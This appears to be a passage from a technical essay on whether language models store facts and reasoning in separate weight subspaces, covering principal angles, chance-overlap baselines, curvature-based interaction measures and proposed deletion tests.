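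Different kinds of input can be far from orthogonal. At layer 22 of OLMo-2, Merullo and colleagues found that memorised passages activated the bottom half of the curvature directions only 23% more strongly than ordinary text did. If the two kinds of text had orthogonal input directions, each would have barely activated the other's.

### Principal angles and chance overlap

Principal angles describe how much two subspaces overlap. If recall depends on a p-dimensional subspace F and reasoning on a q-dimensional subspace R, the first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in F and any vector in R. The second is the smallest angle between a vector in F and a vector in R that are each orthogonal to the vector already chosen from the same subspace. This continues until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. If the columns of Q_F and Q_R are orthonormal bases for F and R,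 the singular values of Q_FᵀQ_R are the cosines of the principal angles.

In three dimensions, let F be the plane containing (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let R be the plane containing (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8):

```
              [ 1   0  ]
Q_F^T Q_R  =  [ 0  0.6 ]
```

The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the angles are 0 and 53 degrees, and the planes share one direction. A common summary is the average squared cosine, here (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger.

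Random subspaces also overlap a little. The projection of a random unit vector in n dimensions onto R has an expected squared length of q/n. The p orthonormal vectors that span a random F therefore have an expected total squared overlap of pq/n with R. For two 40-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, that is 1,600/4,096, or 0.39 in total and about 1% per direction. The angles vary, and random matrix theory gives about 79 degrees for the smallest of the 40. If a study found that all the angles between recall and reasoning subspaces of these sizes were at least 79 degrees, chance alone could explain the result.

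Chance overlap grows with the size of the subspaces. In a 4,096-dimensional space, two random 1,000-dimensional subspaces overlap by about 24% per direction on average. Two 3,000-dimensional subspaces must share at least 1,904 dimensions, because their dimensions add up to 6,000 and the space has only 4,096.

The chance level also differs between matrices in the same model. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) estimated 100-dimensional output subspaces for safety and for general usefulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, and found less overlap in feed-forward layers than in attention layers. Chance overlap is 100/4,096, or 2.4%, for an attention matrix and 100/11,008, or 0.9%, for a matrix that maps into the wider feed-forward hidden layer. Some of the difference in measured overlap could therefore come from layer width.

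Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, while two random rank-one 4,096 × 4,096 matrices typically have a cosine of about 1/4,096, or 0.0002. The matrix figure is smaller because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines on the input and output sides. For two random directions in the weight space of a model with half a billion parameters, the typical cosine is about 0.00004. Peng and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.11 between two gradients, which is over 2,000 times that chance level even though it is close to zero.

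These baselines assume that all directions are equally likely, but in real models, activations and the weight updates that depend on them lie mostly along a small share of directions. The subspaces for two unrelated tasks can therefore overlap more than random subspaces do. A better baseline for comparing facts with reasoning would be the overlap between two unrelated sets of facts, or between two unrelated kinds of reasoning.

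### Near-zero cosines in trained models

In *Knowledge is Not Enough*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on five long documents, then used reinforcement learning to improve its answers to questions about them. The average cosine between the two weight changes was −0.0018, and the researchers conclude that knowledge and skills occupy "disentangled subspaces".

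They also compared the weight changes from fine-tuning on two sets of documents with unrelated facts. These changes were nearly orthogonal too, with a cosine of only 0.031. Two reinforcement learning changes had a cosine of 0.026. Both figures are still more than ten times the cosine between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changes, so the two kinds of training did change the weights in different ways.

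This difference is probably not one between facts and reasoning. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answering questions without the documents, which is factual recall by the definition in the first section. The two stages also differed in training objective and learning rate.

The order of training also matters. Tang and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. In Qi and colleagues' comparisons, the cosine between rotation parts stayed below 0.008 when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. When the runs started separately from the same base model, it was between 0.003 and 0.146, with one exception. Qi and colleagues explain that the second stage moves into directions the first left unused. It can also partly undo the first stage, and in six of 12 cases the cosine was significantly below zero. Training in sequence can thus produce near-orthogonal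 changes even when the two stages would have overlapped if run separately. This does not fully explain Tang and colleagues' result, because they also found cosines near zero between fine-tuning on one set of documents and reinforcement learning on another.

The exception was a pair of 14-billion-parameter models, one fine-tuned and one trained by reinforcement learning on the same data, whose weight changes had a cosine of 0.98. Qi and colleagues conclude that the data and the amount of training matter more than the method. But the reinforcement learning model differed from the base by about 8% of the size of its weights, compared with 0.1% to 0.5% for four of the five other models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base. Perhaps both models started from a version of the base that had already been trained further, in which case that shared training would dominate both changes.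 An overlap test should subtract the weights from which each run actually started.

Near-orthogonality is also common between skills. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) found that the weight changes from reinforcement learning on different tasks were approximately orthogonal. If two skills are as close to orthogonal as a skill and a set of facts, the angle does not distinguish facts from another skill.

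The formula for the cosine also needs checking. Ye and colleagues, whose near-zero cosines appeared in the section on reasoning training, printed a formula that uses the square root of the sum of the squared entry-by-entry products instead of the plain sum. With that formula, a 4,096 × 4,096 rank-one matrix built from two vectors with normally distributed entries would score about 0.0007 when compared with itself, instead of 1. If Ye and colleagues computed the cosine as printed, their near-zero values would not show that the updates differed. Their separate input and output angles do not have this problem.

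Tang and colleagues' best evidence comes from test scores rather than angles. They added the weight change from reinforcement learning to models fine-tuned on other documents. On questions about passages from the SQuAD dataset, asked without the passages, the combined model scored 56.9%, against 47.0% for the best earlier method. A change learned on one category of software tools raised success on 20 other categories by an average of 10.3 points. The change therefore worked with facts absent from its own training. But even if facts and reasoning shared the same weights, the change could do this by making the model better at using whatever it has memorised.

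### Orthogonal parts can interact

Let a and b be two parts of a model's weights, each written as one long list of numbers. If they work independently, deleting both should raise the error by as much as the two separate deletions combined. To second order, any difference is

(cost of deleting both) − (cost of deleting a) − (cost of deleting b) ≈ aᵀHb

where H is the matrix of loss curvature. This interaction is proportional to the ordinary dot product aᵀb if the curvature is the same in every direction, but not in general.

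Suppose a model has two weights, and removing the amounts (x, y) from them raises the loss by ½(3x² + y²). The parts (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. Deleting either one raises the loss by 2, but deleting both removes (2, 0) and raises it by 6, so the interaction is 6 − 2 − 2 = 2. The parts (1, 1) and (1, −3) are not orthogonal, yet they do not interact, because deleting them separately raises the loss by 2 and 6, and deleting both raises it by 8.

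For two parts M_a and M_b of one weight matrix, K-FAC approximates aᵀHb by

tr(M_aᵀ G M_b A)

where A and G are the same input and gradient matrices as in the curvature edit, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. For rank-one parts u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ, this is (u₁ᵀGu₂)(v₁ᵀAv₂). Two singular components can therefore interact, because u₁·u₂ = 0 does not make u₁ᵀGu₂ zero. The kept and deleted parts in the curvature edit never interact under K-FAC, because their directions are eigenvectors of G and A. That is also true by construction, so it is not evidence that the parts work independently.

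Tang and colleagues infer that two weight changes function independently from the near-zero cosine between them. This inference assumes that the layer's inputs vary equally in all directions. They justify the assumption by layer normalisation, but normalisation does not spread the inputs evenly over directions. Without the assumption, the average dot product between the outputs of the two changes is tr(M_aᵀM_bA), where M_a and M_b are the changes and A is the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x. This can be large even if M_a and M_b are orthogonal to each other.

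They also argue that the outputs must be nearly orthogonal for almost every input. This can fail for low-rank changes. If M_a = uv₁ᵀ and M_b = uv₂ᵀ, with v₁ and v₂ orthogonal, the cosine between the matrices is zero, but their outputs both lie along u, so they are parallel or opposite whenever both are nonzero.

### Weight disentanglement

Research on model merging has a more useful definition of independence, called weight disentanglement. The change in weights from fine-tuning is a "task vector", and adding several task vectors to the original model can combine their skills. Weight disentanglement means that each task vector changes the model's behaviour only on inputs from its own task. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) aim for this property in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, and credit it to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues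 (2023).

For a linear approximation of the model, Porrello and colleagues show that adding a task vector b changes the outputs on another task's inputs by an average squared amount of bᵀHb, where H is a curvature matrix computed from the other task's data. They estimate this quantity with K-FAC and penalise it during fine-tuning. Their models are therefore disentangled because of this penalty.

The same idea gives a double dissociation a mathematical form. Let H_F be the curvature on factual questions and H_R the curvature on reasoning questions. For a fact part a and a reasoning part b, the approximate costs should be:

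| Part deleted | Cost to recall | Cost to reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fact part, a | ½aᵀH_Fa, large | ½aᵀH_Ra, near zero |
| Reasoning part, b | ½bᵀH_Fb, near zero | ½bᵀH_Rb, large |

If the model fits this pattern, the interaction is small too. When the Fisher information is used as the curvature, |aᵀH_R b| ≤ √(aᵀH_R a · bᵀH_R b), so a part that matters little for reasoning can interact only weakly with the reasoning part. A small interaction does not imply the pattern, because two parts that do not interact could each serve both abilities.

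The table does not include the angle between a and b. Suppose recall depends only on the sum of two weights and reasoning only on the second weight. Changing the first weight alone then harms recall and spares reasoning, while raising the first and lowering the second by the same amount harms reasoning and spares recall. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet the two changes are only 45 degrees apart. Near-orthogonality is neither necessary nor sufficient for removing facts without harming reasoning.

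Like the gradient bound in the first section, these formulas hold only for small changes, so researchers also need to delete the parts and retest the model.

### An overlap test with a known answer

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for measuring overlap in *Transformers learn factored representations*, because they knew which subspaces to expect. They generated training data from five independent hidden processes. At each step, every process produced a symbol, and a single token stood for the combination of all five. The transformer received only these tokens, from a vocabulary of 432, with nothing to indicate that each one had five parts.

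Tracking all combinations of the hidden states would take a model 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take ten. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, down from about 100 before training.

To find the subspace for one process, Shai and colleagues kept the symbols of the other four fixed, varied only that process, and subtracted the average activation. They repeated this for many settings of the fixed symbols and took the main directions of the remaining variation. They computed the average squared cosine for every pair of processes. The two leading directions of each process became nearly orthogonal to those of the others during training.

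The baseline was a set of untrained networks, in which the subspaces already overlapped substantially. Two random planes in this 120-dimensional space would overlap by only 1.7% by chance, so a comparison with random planes alone would not have shown how much overlap existed before training.

A second check in the study is weaker than Shai and colleagues suggest. They compared the summed dimensions of the five subspaces, 14, with the 12 dimensions of the combined data, and they treat matching totals as a sign of orthogonality. Matching totals show only that the subspaces have no direction in common. Two lines ten degrees apart would also match, because each has one dimension and together they span two.

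Most of this evidence concerns activations, but the token-embedding matrix, which consists of trained weights, showed the same structure. It had about 12 non-negligible singular values, the number needed to represent the five symbols separately.

One could adapt the method to facts and reasoning with prompts such as "Give the first letter of the capital of France". Varying the country while keeping the operation fixed would give a subspace for the fact, and varying the operation (last letter, number of letters) while keeping the country fixed would give one for the operation. The two subspaces might separate less cleanly than in Shai and colleagues' data, because the operation applies to the retrieved fact and the two are not independent processes.

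### A full test on an open-data model

No published study appears to meet all of these requirements at once. OLMo-2 would be a suitable model, because researchers could count how often each fact and each kind of inference appears in its public training data. A full test would have these steps:

1. Choose factual and reasoning questions with similar formats, lengths, numbers of steps and starting accuracy. Include common and rare examples of both.
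2. Split each set in half and estimate a subspace from each half. If two halves of the same fact set overlap by only 5%, the method is unreliable, and an overlap of 1% between facts and reasoning means little.
3. Compare the overlap between facts and reasoning with the overlap between unrelated fact sets, between unrelated reasoning sets and between random subspaces of the same sizes.
4. Delete the fact part and test both abilities, then do the same for the reasoning part. Use new facts, new kinds of reasoning and new question formats.
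5. Repeat the deletions with random parts of equal size.
6. Repeat everything on models trained from different random seeds, and on rewritten versions of one model that compute the same function.

Merullo and colleagues' benchmarks, such as trivia with and without a source, offer a starting point for the questions.

Qi and colleagues' results show why the random deletions matter. In an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the reshaping part of the change lowered the average mathematics score from 60.4% to 56.1%, while removing a random part of equal size lowered it to 45.2%, so the model depended less on the reshaping part than on a random one. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the reshaping part lowered the score from 49.2% to 28.9%, while removing a random part lowered it by only five points. Ideally, the random parts should also match the deleted part in how much they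 change the layer's outputs, since two parts of equal size can change the outputs on real inputs by very different amounts.

Comparison tasks matter just as much. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safe behaviour in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the main directions of the change from safety training, then fine-tuned the models on harmful answers or on mathematics. Keeping only the part of the harmful change along those directions made the models more harmful than keeping an equally large random part. The same projection also preserved more of the gain in mathematics than a random one, so the directions affected behaviour strongly whatever the task. Without the mathematics comparison, the first result would suggest that the directions govern safety.

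When Ponkshe and colleagues removed these directions from a weight change learned from a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, the model's usefulness and harmfulness fell together. A supposed fact subspace could likewise consist of directions that matter for all abilities, and only tests of abilities other than factual recall would reveal this.

Including common and rare items would help to distinguish the three hypotheses from the first section. If researchers deleted a supposed fact part large enough to remove most rare facts, the hypotheses would predict:

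| Tested on | Clean partition | Continuum | Thorough sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | Damaged | Mostly spared | Damaged |
| Rare facts | Damaged | Damaged | Damaged |
| Common kinds of inference | Spared | Mostly spared | Damaged |
| Rare kinds of inference | Spared | Damaged | Damaged |

Showing that an ability is spared takes more data than showing that it is damaged. With 250 questions and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% confidence interval extends about five points in each direction, so a real loss of three points could go unnoticed. Narrowing the interval to two points in each direction takes about 1,800 questions. Researchers should decide in advance the largest loss they would still count as sparing the ability, then use enough questions to rule out a larger one.

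They should also say beforehand which results would refute the claim. Larson (2026), in *When the Gradient Sees Rank*, did this for small networks that store pairs of vectors in a matrix. Exact recall of K independent pairs requires a matrix of rank at least K. Larson stated that his conclusions would be in doubt if networks limited to rank K − 1 reached 90% of the unrestricted networks' success in several settings. For facts and reasoning, the claim of separate subspaces should fail if:

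- facts and reasoning overlap as much as two unrelated kinds of reasoning do;
- either deletion harms both abilities to a similar degree;
- random deletions of equal size produce the same pattern;
- the pattern disappears for new question formats or in an equivalent version of the model.

Larson's experiments also illustrate two practical problems. First, an early failure did not mean that the task was impossible. With eight items to store, only one of five networks succeeded after 20,000 training steps, but four did after 40,000. Second, measures of the whole matrix were misleading, because the successful 16 × 16 matrices used all 16 dimensions although the task needed only eight. Larson had to separate the part acting within the eight-dimensional task subspace from the rest. He then found that what the matrix sent from that subspace to directions outside it was less than 1.5% of the matrix's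 size. The same calculation could show how much of a fact's input reaches the output directions used for reasoning.

### What a theorem would have to prove

A theorem needs a data model that defines facts and rules before it mentions any weights. For example, some prompts could ask for one of K stored associations with no common pattern, while others require the model to apply a rule to new inputs. The proof would then have to show that training produces

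W = W_rule + W_fact + E

where E is a small error. The definitions of W_rule and W_fact have to come from the data. If the theorem defined W_rule as the strongest singular components and W_fact as the rest, the two would be orthogonal by construction.

Next, the theorem has to bound the cross terms. Each kind of separation corresponds to a different one:

- **Input separation:** W_rule W_factᵀ is close to zero.
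- **Output separation:** W_ruleᵀ W_fact is close to zero.
- **No interaction under K-FAC:** tr(W_ruleᵀ G W_fact A) is close to zero.

The rank requirement for exact recall limits input separation. If a rule uses r of n input directions, the remaining directions allow exact recall of at most n − r independent facts. With n = 4,096 and r = 40, the limit is 4,056 facts. The fuller memories described earlier, in which the right answer only has to rank first, leave no input directions free.

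These bounds would establish that separate parts exist, but an engineer sees only their sum, W. The rule can be recovered from W only if the rule's singular values are clearly separated from those of the facts. The Davis–Kahan theorem, or Wedin's version for singular vectors, then limits how far the facts can rotate the rule's directions. Zhu and colleagues applied this kind of bound to reasoning training. If a rule of rank one has strength 10 and the strongest fact component has strength 2, the gap is about 8. The sine of the angle between the rule's direction in W and its true direction is then at most 2/8, so the angle is at most about 14 degrees.

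If the facts behave like random noise, as the spectrum of a full associative memory suggests, the actual angle is only about 6 degrees. But if the rule's strength is below 1, which is half the strength of the strongest fact component, the leading singular directions of a large matrix do not reveal the rule.

Researchers have proved or derived several of the pieces, mostly in separate models:

| Piece | Closest existing result | What is missing |
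|---|---|---|
| Data with facts and a rule | Farné and colleagues' rules-and-facts model | A single weight matrix that holds both |
| Training result | Chen and colleagues' theorem for two input tokens | Useful facts in place of noise, and more than two inputs |
| Bound on cross terms | Shai and colleagues' proof that independent processes can have orthogonal representations without loss | A proof that training finds them |
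| Spectral gap | Bernstein and colleagues' threshold for telling informative features from barcodes | Memorised content worth keeping |

Two proofs described earlier are evidence against near-orthogonality: one by Ghosal and colleagues about memorised text, and one by Huang and colleagues about facts and their implications. A proof of near-orthogonality would need assumptions that exclude both cases, such as that the facts share no pattern and that the training method does not favour reusing existing features.

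A proof would be easiest for facts with random input vectors, but near-orthogonality would then follow largely from the assumption of randomness. In 4,096 dimensions, a random input vector has only about 1% of its squared length in a 40-dimensional rule subspace, even before training. But the inputs of 1,000 such facts together span a subspace that contains, on average, 24% of the squared length of each rule direction. To be relevant to language models, the theorem would have to allow for learned embeddings, because training could move the facts' input vectors towards or away from the rule's directions.
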